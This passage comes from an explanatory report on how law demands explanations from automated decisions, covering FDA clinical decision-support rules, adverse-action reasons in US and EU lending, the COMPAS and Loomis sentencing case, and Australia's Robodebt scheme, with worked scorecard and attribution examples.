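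Kern presents the result as a proof of concept and notes that the language models wrote the cases from the same seven criteria the engine applies. Kern tested the email exchange on only six ambiguous cases, playing the doctor. Four became eligible, and the other two stayed ambiguous because the replies contained no useful information. Kern did not rerun the system to see whether its answers changed. Like the other studies, this one measured accuracy and time. The reviewers classified the cases themselves and never saw the system's reasons, so the experiment does not show whether a doctor would notice a wrongly extracted fact.

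None of these systems explains anything to the patient. Prescreening happens before anyone contacts the patient, so a patient the software wrongly rejects may never learn that there was a decision. The records could support a good explanation, such as "your creatinine was 1.6 and the limit is 1.5", and if someone sent it, the patient could ask for a new test or point out that the result was old.

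### The FDA's condition of independent review

In the United States, explanation can determine whether software counts as a medical device at all. A law of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026. CITI Program, a training organisation, summarises the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

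- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns in other medical signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's data or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

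Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA then regulates it as a device. In effect, a doctor's ability to check the software legally substitutes for the agency's own scrutiny.

According to a summary in the National Law Review, developers should meet the fourth criterion by describing the methods, data, validation and limitations in plain language and including patient-specific information in the output. So even a perfect reasoning trace would not be enough if the doctor could not find out where the rules came from or how often the system misreads a note. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now also counts time-critical decisions against independent review, without settling which decisions are time-critical. Another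 article in the National Law Review notes that the agency will consider how automated the software is.

Previously, exempt software had to offer a list of options. The law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman reports that the FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if it is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets the other criteria. This could make over-reliance more likely, since a list reminds the doctor that there are alternatives.

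The guidance does not favour a particular technology. Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) says that the same test applies to statistical models, rule engines and generative AI. But some designs can pass it much more easily than others. The criteria suggest roughly the following:

| Design | Can it qualify? |
|---|---|
| Scorecard or written guideline applied to recorded test results | Yes, if the doctor can see the inputs, the sources and the limitations |
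| Language model that extracts facts from notes for a rule engine | Probably, if each fact appears with the words it came from |
| Neural network that gives only a risk score | Unlikely, because a number gives the doctor no basis to review |
| Language model that writes a recommendation and its reasons | Possibly, if the doctor can check the reasons against the record and cited guidelines |
| Any system that analyses a scan or a heart trace, including a hybrid | No, however readable its rules are |
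| Alarm for an emergency | Unlikely, because the doctor has no time for a review |

The ban on images excludes most hybrids with a perception layer, which is sensible because their concepts often have the wrong meanings. Text is still allowed, although a language model can also pick the wrong fact from a note, as with the employer's letter.

The fourth criterion is weak because it concerns what the software is intended to make possible. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians who had the chance to notice a biased model mostly did not. A doctor may be able to review every rule and still approve a wrong recommendation when busy. The FDA could ask developers to have clinicians use the software on cases with planted errors and report the share of errors they catch. This would test whether independent review works, and the same test would apply to hybrid systems and heat maps.

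The exemption covers only recommendations to professionals, and Covington notes that the guidance still does not address tools for patients. A patient who gets advice directly from software is less able than a doctor to review its basis, so there is a good argument for keeping these tools under the FDA's scrutiny.

The rules for generative AI that counts as a medical device are not yet settled. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper that proposes assessing risk along two axes. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes these as how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Neither axis covers readability, although it could affect the first, because a device may need to act less independently if a doctor can check its reasoning.

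Groups representing hospitals and doctors have asked the agency to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is hard to reconcile with the exemption for decision support, which assumes that the doctor can evaluate the device's output. That assumption is reasonable for a seven-line rule and a quoted blood test, but much less so for a language model's recommendation when nobody outside the company has seen how often the model is wrong.

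## Lending: the reasons a refused applicant is owed

A person refused a loan usually has a legal right to know why. In the United States, the lender has to name the specific factors that counted against the applicant. In the European Union, the applicant should be able to understand how the lender used their data and challenge the decision.

### Reading reasons off a scorecard

In the United States, the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, describes ways to choose the reasons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*.

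Suppose a bank's scorecard covers three attributes and an applicant needs 130 points to pass:

| Attribute | Applicant | Highest possible | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment as a share of income | 35 | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 60 | 45 | 42 |
| Share of card limit in use | 45 | 60 | 37 | 43 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 132 | 150 |

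The applicant has 100 points, so the bank refuses the loan. One method in the commentary compares each attribute with the average of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. The applicant is 25 points below that average on time in the job and 15 below on repayments, but 8 above on card use. The bank would list time in the job as its first reason and repayments as its second. Another method uses the average of all applicants. The applicant is then 30 points below average on repayments and 22 below on time in the job, so the bank would list repayments first.

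A bank could also count the points lost from the maximum, which are 45, 40 and 15. It might then give card use as a third reason, even though the applicant did better on it than the average applicant. The commentary accepts other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of the first two.

So even a readable scorecard can produce more than one list of reasons, because "points lost" depends on what the applicant is compared with. But the disagreement is easy to see and check, because anyone with the table can work out that the applicant is 30 points short and how many points each attribute could add.

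The law does not require the bank to share any of this. The bank may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short, and it doesn't have to disclose the points or the pass mark. The regulation also doesn't set a number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

### Why a neural score can yield different reasons

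A neural network has no table of points, so the bank has to estimate how much each attribute contributed. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes Baseline Shapley, a relative of SHAP that fills in missing attributes with values from a chosen comparison applicant. A simpler method is to change one attribute at a time to the comparison applicant's value and record how far the score falls.

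These two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose a network's risk score has a cut-off of 0.60. An applicant with a missed card payment, a missed loan payment and a short time in her job scores 0.81. A comparison applicant with none of these problems scores 0.52. One missed payment adds 0.24, a second adds nothing more, and a short time in the job adds 0.05.

| Possible reason | One attribute at a time | Baseline Shapley |
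|---|---|---|
| Missed card payment | 0 | 0.12 |
| Missed loan payment | 0 | 0.12 |
| Short time in job | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The simpler method lists her job as the only reason. If she stayed in it for a few years and reapplied, her score would still be 0.76 and the bank would refuse her again. Baseline Shapley ranks the missed payments first, which is much more useful here.

Testing whether the reasons are faithful may not settle which to use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. This happens in the example if the bank can give only one reason, either "missed card payment" or "short time in job". The sufficiency test keeps only the stated reason. The missed card payment alone gives a score of 0.76 and the short time in the job alone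 gives 0.57, so the missed payment is the better explanation on this test. The comprehensiveness test removes the stated reason instead. The score stays at 0.81 without the missed card payment but falls to 0.76 without the short time in the job, so the short time in the job is the better explanation on this test.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a lender should justify its choice of test by the purpose of the refusal notice. They examine a procedure that a US bank proposed, which selects reasons by their average Baseline Shapley contribution. They conclude that the purpose and rules of refusal notices support some of the choices made in the procedure but do not settle others.

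The choice of comparison group can affect the reasons given for a refusal even more than the model's accuracy does. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, applied Baseline Shapley to boosted trees trained on simulated credit records. They compared each refused applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed, chosen first at random and then for their similarity to the refused applicant. Switching from the random group to the similar one changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which was known because the data were simulated, changed it for only about 7%. The researchers did not test a neural network, but the method uses only a model's scores, so a neural network's scores could have the same problem.

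In the most extreme case found, an applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of the limit on revolving credit, such as cards. The randomly chosen group was also using 53% on average, so missed payments were the leading reason in that comparison and credit use counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the more similar group had missed payments too, but they were using only 27% of their limits, so credit use became the leading reason, although the applicant's record and the model were the same. The method also scored the balance, the limit and the share in use together, so it did not show which of them the notice should mention.

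A bank using a scorecard also has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. But a given attribute always earns the same points on a scorecard, so this choice changes only the number the bank subtracts the applicant's points from. In a network, an attribute's effect can depend on the other attributes, so the choice can also change how much the attribute counts.

### What remains of the American guidance

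The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. An endnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. The circular also notes that telling an applicant only that they missed the qualifying score is not enough under Regulation B.

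Under a second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders could not simply tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample forms. If a model refused someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, even if the lender believed the profession predicted income. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough.

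CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and neither is in force as of December 2026. But they were policy statements that interpreted existing law, and that law still applies. Lenders must still give specific reasons, and under the commentary, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The commentary makes no exception for complex models, so a court could reach the same conclusions as the circulars. Lenders and applicants no longer have the bureau's statement that it would read the law this way.

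Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendment removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be discriminatory because of its results. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. None of these changes removes the duty to give reasons.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that, according to the advocacy group Better Markets, a new AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fails to address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group had also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. The demand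 for explanations overlaps with existing law, but audits could show whether the reasons in the notices are true.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This could help more than a list of factors when the bank applies a sound rule to incorrect data.

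### When the score is the decision

In the EU, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

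These rights could be easy to avoid if one company calculates a credit score and another uses it to refuse an applicant. The first could say it had made no decision, and the second that it did not know how the score was calculated. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The agency, which knows how it calculated the score, then has to provide the explanation.

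The ruling also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign each refusal, since a lender can draw strongly on a score even when a person makes the final decision. If the score is only a minor consideration, Article 22 may not apply. The court did not decide how much the agency has to explain, which was the question in the next case.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading judgment on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough.

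The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic to CK. The agency appealed, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. In 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR because it had neither given her meaningful information nor adequately justified why it could not. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received also showed her credit standing as very good, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

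The 2019 decision was final, but the agency provided no further information, and the City of Vienna rejected CK's request to enforce the decision. She went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The list sounds much like a description of a scorecard, and if the system was one, it was a black box in Rudin's sense only because the agency kept it secret.

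The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that a person in CK's position can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and it must let her understand which of her data the agency used. The Court of Justice tied this standard to Article 22, since people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it.

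A company does not meet the standard by sending someone an algorithm or another complex formula, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It must explain the processing even when it is complex. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and the Vienna court could decide whether it was enough for CK.

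Because of the word "actually", the agency had to explain the procedure that produced the assessment behind the refusal, even if it had shown CK a different assessment. A bank that uses a simpler model to explain a neural network could similarly give a refused applicant a clear account of a model that would have approved the loan.

People can check whether the data are correct under another part of Article 15, which gives them access to the data. The court said that CK could use this right to obtain the actual credit profile. An applicant could presumably also use it to obtain the income figure that a network had read from their payslip, since that figure is personal data too.

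The court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The court also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

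The legal blog Data Protection Report notes that it is still unclear what a company must provide when even its developers do not fully understand the model. Counterfactual explanations may take a lot of work in such cases and may still be approximate. The blog also cites research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority on explanations of credit decisions, in which people who were told more about how an algorithm worked showed worse judgement on average. This supports the court's view that more detail does not always make an explanation better.

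### The newer European rights

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers have also had rights under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) explains that Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The applicant can ask for human intervention and a clear explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

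Article 86 of the AI Act covers a wider range of decisions. They need not be fully automated, so it can cover a loan officer's decision that relies on a risk score. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, life and health insurance, and credit scoring, but not fraud detection.

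It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to these uses from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. A bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect. Applicants therefore cannot count on Article 86 before December 2027.

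The uncertainty may matter little for consumer loans. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore applies instead. The uncertainty could matter more for jobs or insurance, which that directive does not cover.

Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. In November 2025, separately from the AI Act amendment, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed. A lender could then treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal does not seem to have become law, since SmarterArticles still described Article 22 in its original form in November 2026. The change would let lenders automate refusals more easily, but it would not in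 itself remove the right to an explanation.

### The payslip systems under these rules

Suppose again that an applicant earns 2,800 euros a month and wants a loan with repayments of 800 euros, which the 30% rule allows. The hybrid misreads the income as 2,500 and refuses the loan, and the end-to-end network refuses it with a risk score of 0.81. The typed-in rule refuses it only if the clerk also enters the wrong income. The three systems compare roughly as follows:

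| Requirement | Typed-in rule | Hybrid | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons (US) | Yes | Yes, if "income" means income | Only if the bank can validate its estimates |
| Procedure and principles actually applied (EU) | Yes | Probably, if the bank also discloses the automatic reading | Uncertain |
| Effect of different data (suggested by the EU court) | Exact calculation | Exact calculation | Search by rerunning the network |
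| Applicant can find the wrong income | If the bank shows the figure | If the bank shows the figure | Perhaps not, as there may be no separate figure |

The American standard makes little use of the hybrid's main advantage. A notice giving the reason "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would name the factor the rule used, but the applicant would not see the income figure of 2,500 and could easily assume that the bank had a stricter policy. The applicant could spot the mistake only if the bank printed the income along with the reason. Colorado's law should require this if the network's reading counts as data the AI used.

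The European standard suits the hybrid better. The bank can say that software read an income of 2,500 euros from the payslip, that the policy limits repayments to 30% of income, and that an income of about 2,667 euros would have been enough. The applicant can check the income figure and use it to contest the refusal. The bank probably does not have to explain how the network processed each pixel, since the court does not want a description of every step.

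With the end-to-end network, the bank could edit the income on the scan and rerun the network until the score fell below 0.60. That might satisfy the court's suggestion about different data, and the result would accurately describe the model's behavior. But it would not show that the network had misread the original payslip, or whether the employer's logo had also affected the score. Attribution scores have the same limitation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Edwards and Veale, who pointed out in 2017 that attribution scores can be accurate and still not help people challenge or correct a decision.

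When a bank already has an applicant's income and repayment history as figures, a scorecard or a short rule can usually give the reasons for a refusal without a neural network. The bank needs a more complex model only if that model predicts defaults much better.

A hybrid is more useful when the facts are in documents, for example when a self-employed applicant sends a year of invoices. The network can extract the income, and the scorecard can use it like any other recorded figure. The bank can also ask the applicant to check and correct the extracted income, which would catch many misreadings before they led to a refusal.

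## Courts and public agencies: risk scores and automated rules

A defendant cannot choose another court, and a person on benefits usually has only one agency to deal with, whereas a refused borrower can try another bank. Two well-known cases, one American and one Australian, show that even a fairly simple calculation can fail the people it affects. In the American case, a company kept its formula secret. The Australian formula was unlawful, though anyone could have followed it.

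### A sentence and a secret score

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that someone will commit another crime. COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing this rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

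Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not check the scores and that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It pointed out that he had seen the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including his 12 earlier arrests, and could have corrected any wrong answers. But neither he nor the judge could have worked out how much a wrong answer mattered, such as whether his rating would fall if he had really had eight arrests. The two sides also disagreed about whether COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men.

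The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes the scores must warn the judge that:

- the company keeps the weights secret;
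- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin;
- its developers intended it for prison and parole staff, not for sentencing.

These warnings may make a judge more careful, but they give the defendant little to dispute. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and received few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe. The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this. If a computer program had set the sentence, someone could have tested that statement by running the program again without the scores.

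### Secrecy and complexity are separate problems

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, criticise COMPAS for being both complicated and secret. It is complicated because it comes with a questionnaire of 137 items, which leaves a lot of room for typing errors. But the formula in its documentation is short:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × problems with work and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

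This is a scorecard, so a defendant's lawyer could add up the points if the company published the weights and how it calculates the last three inputs.

The company doesn't publish how COMPAS calculates its scores, so outsiders can't confirm that it uses this formula. Rudin and colleagues tested the formula on records from Broward County, Florida. If it were correct, the lowest score at each age should fall in a straight line as age rises. Instead, the lowest score fell more steeply among young people than among older ones. They estimate that each extra year lowers the violence score by 0.205 before about age 22, but by only 0.025 after about 48. This matters because the news organisation ProPublica had assumed a straight line when it concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

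The estimate depends on assumptions about inputs that Rudin and colleagues could not see. The company's side objected that the researchers had treated an informal description as the exact calculation. In reply, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* asked whether the real formula first transforms age in some undisclosed way, a question that publishing the formula would settle.

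### Predicting reoffending with two facts

A secret formula might be easier to defend if it predicted much better than a public one. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested this on 6,907 people from Broward County, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. Their program, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises:

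share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

They set λ to 0.005, so an extra rule was worth adding only if it corrected more than 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people. CORELS also proves that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total. When it could use only age and prior convictions, it found this list:

IF the person has more than three prior convictions, THEN predict a new crime.
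ELSE IF the person is under 25 and has two or three prior convictions, THEN predict a new crime.
ELSE predict no new crime.

Slightly longer lists that also used the defendant's sex were right 66.5% of the time on new cases, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The list above was about as accurate. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 54% of the time.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, also found that a simple formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS. They then asked people recruited online to predict recidivism from short descriptions of 1,000 defendants. According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the pooled answers were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%, but the people and COMPAS agreed on only 69.2% of the defendants. Two methods can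 therefore have similar overall accuracy and still make different predictions for many individuals, which gives a defendant good reason to ask why a court relied on one of them.

The company, now called equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items assess what help an offender needs and are not used in the risk score. It also objected that the researchers had not tested their model on an independent sample. The second objection has some merit, because the simple models were trained on Broward County's own records, which may have given them an advantage there.

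Other researchers defended statistical tools against the comparison with untrained people. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* argues that the algorithm was more accurate than individuals and as accurate as a group of 20. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with similar results, but found that people did worse than the tools on three other sets of cases. In one of these sets, 58% of the offenders who later returned to prison were in the half that people rated riskiest. The figure was 74% for the commercial tool and 80% for a logistic regression that the researchers fitted.

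These results give courts a good reason to prefer a formula to unaided judgement, but they don't justify choosing a secret one. In the comparisons Lin and colleagues report, their regression did at least as well as the commercial tools, and such a regression can be published as a table of weights.

A published model can still be unfair. CORELS's rules wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones, much as COMPAS did, although the rules don't use race. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, averaging 4.4 crimes against 2.6 for white defendants. But a court can read the rules to see where the disparity comes from and debate whether prior convictions should count so heavily. Officials have also miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment in serious criminal cases, even though it is completely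 transparent and uses only nine factors.

COMPAS is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study, tests its predictions at a New Mexico jail and notes that such tools need continual revalidation because the people in custody change over time.

### How averaging an income created a debt

The arithmetic behind Australia's Robodebt scheme was even simpler than a scorecard. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to look for people who had received too much in benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but, as Information Age explains, the scheme relied on yearly totals from the tax office and averaged them:

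assumed income per fortnight = yearly income / 26

Suppose a woman works for half the year and claims benefits for the other half. Under a simplified version of the rules, she can receive 600 dollars a fortnight, minus half of any income above 200 dollars.

| | What happened | What the average implies |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | Income of 2,000, no benefit claimed | Income of 1,000 |
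| 13 fortnights out of work | No income, benefit of 600 | Income of 1,000, benefit of 200 |
| Benefit due for the year | 7,800 | 2,600 |

She received 7,800 dollars, all of it correctly. At an income of 1,000 dollars a fortnight, her benefit would be 600 − 0.5 × 800 = 200 dollars a fortnight, so the program calculates that she owes 5,200 dollars. The method gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, so testing it on them would not reveal the error. But many people claim benefits because their income varies.

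A trace of this calculation would be short, complete and faithful. The mistake is that "income in this fortnight" means a yearly average. The self-driving car that labelled pedestrians "red light" had a similar problem, but its wrong meaning came from training, while people chose the one used here.

The Federal Court found income averaging unlawful in 2019. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, then heard from 115 people. In 2023, it concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words Prime Minister Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commissioner's preface, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*,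 the commission's report found that the scheme was known from the start to conflict with social security law. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that a sealed chapter recommended legal action against several people involved.

According to Mortgage Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020 (The New Daily, 2023). The inquiry later uncovered information that the settlement had not taken into account, and in June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The scheme has now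 cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The government also plans to exempt the new payments from tax and income tests so that they don't reduce anyone's benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

Showing the woman in the example how the agency had calculated her debt would have helped her only a little. She could have checked the division and found it correct. To contest the debt, she would have had to know that each fortnight counts separately under the law, then find payslips that might be several years old. The agency had no such evidence itself. An explanation is much less useful when the person affected has to disprove the decision. The EU's AI Act would probably not help in such a case either, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

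### What a legal reason has to do

A causal explanation describes what produced a decision, but a legal reason has to show that the law permits it. The agency needs a valid rule, evidence for the facts, and an argument that the rule applies to those facts, and it has to answer the affected person's objections. The Robodebt formula fully explains why the woman received a bill, but it doesn't justify the bill, because no law allowed the agency to treat her average income as her income in each fortnight. If she objects that she earned nothing in March, an official has to either explain why that makes no difference or cancel the debt. The program can't do either unless somebody adds a step to consider her objection.

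Wisconsin's sentencing law draws a similar distinction. Judges misuse their discretion if they impose a sentence "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process". They must explain how the sentence serves purposes such as deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from the public. The Loomis judgment cites scholars who point out that someone's risk of committing future crimes does not affect how much blame they deserve for a past one. Even a perfectly accurate, published risk score could therefore explain why a judge chose a long sentence without justifying it as retribution.

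Conversely, a stated reason can justify a decision without having caused it. A judge may choose a sentence by intuition and find the legal grounds afterwards. An appeal court can check those grounds against the law and the evidence, and uphold the sentence if the grounds are sound. Accepting such reasons from software is riskier, because a hidden cause, such as a person's district, could affect thousands of decisions in the same way even if each has an acceptable stated reason. People who appeal against an automated decision therefore need a faithful explanation as well as a legal justification.

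### Turning "reasonable" into a rule

Suppose a law requires people on benefits to report a new job "within a reasonable time". Lawyers call a term like "reasonable" open-textured, because nobody can list in advance all the circumstances that affect whether it applies. A programmer who has to automate the law might write:

late = (date of report − first day of job) > 14 days

The number 14 is not in the law, so somebody had to choose it. Under this rule, a man who reports a new job after 20 days is late, even if he spent most of that time in hospital. A court might well find his delay reasonable. The programmer could add an exception for hospital stays, but would then have to decide whether caring for a sick child also counts and what proof to require. Checking the rule for mistranslation would not settle these questions, because several translations are defensible and each favours different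 people.

The agency could instead have a language model read the man's letter and decide whether the delay was reasonable. The model could consider circumstances that no programmer had thought of. But if it passes the fact `reasonable_delay(claimant, false)` to a rule engine, the trace will read "the delay was not reasonable, so the penalty applies". This trace explains almost nothing, because the language model made the whole legal judgement before the rule engine applied the penalty.

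Another approach is to reason from earlier cases, and researchers in AI and law have tried to model this reasoning formally. If a tribunal once excused a 20-day delay because the person had spent a week in hospital, it should also excuse the same delay for someone who spent two weeks there, other things being equal. The man could use this argument on appeal, but someone still has to decide which features make two cases comparable.

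The safest design for an agency may be to automate only the easy cases. The program could accept every report made within 14 days and send later ones to an official, who would hear the person's explanation. Someone would still have to choose the 14-day limit, but nobody would lose money just for missing it.

Risk scores also depend on how developers define terms such as "reoffending". The legal scholar Eaglin argues that developers make judgements about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment without any law to guide them. In the Broward County data that Lin and colleagues used, 48% of defendants were rearrested for some crime but only 11% for a violent one, so a judge who reads "high risk of reoffending" needs to know which of these the score predicts. An agency or developer should publish each definition and cut-off, who chose it and why, so that people can challenge these choices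 as well as the facts.

### What a person could use on appeal

The main designs would give someone who appeals quite different material to work with:

| System | What the person could check | What would remain unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Secret risk score | The answers about their record | The weights, and so the effect of a wrong answer |
| Published rule list or scorecard | The facts, the rules and the result | Why its developers chose those rules and definitions |
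| Automated arithmetic, as in Robodebt | Every calculation, if the agency shows it | Whether the law permits the calculation |
| Hybrid that reads documents and applies written rules | Each extracted fact, its source and the rules | How the network read the document, and the legal basis of the rules |
| Language model that decides and writes reasons | The stated reasons, against the law and the record | Whether those reasons decided the case |

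For predicting reoffending, a published rule list or scorecard seems the best option. The inputs are already in criminal records, so no neural network is needed to extract them, and the proprietary tool COMPAS was no more accurate than simple rules in Broward County. With a published rule list or scorecard, a defendant could correct a wrong conviction count, recalculate the result and argue that the score is irrelevant to the purpose of the sentence.

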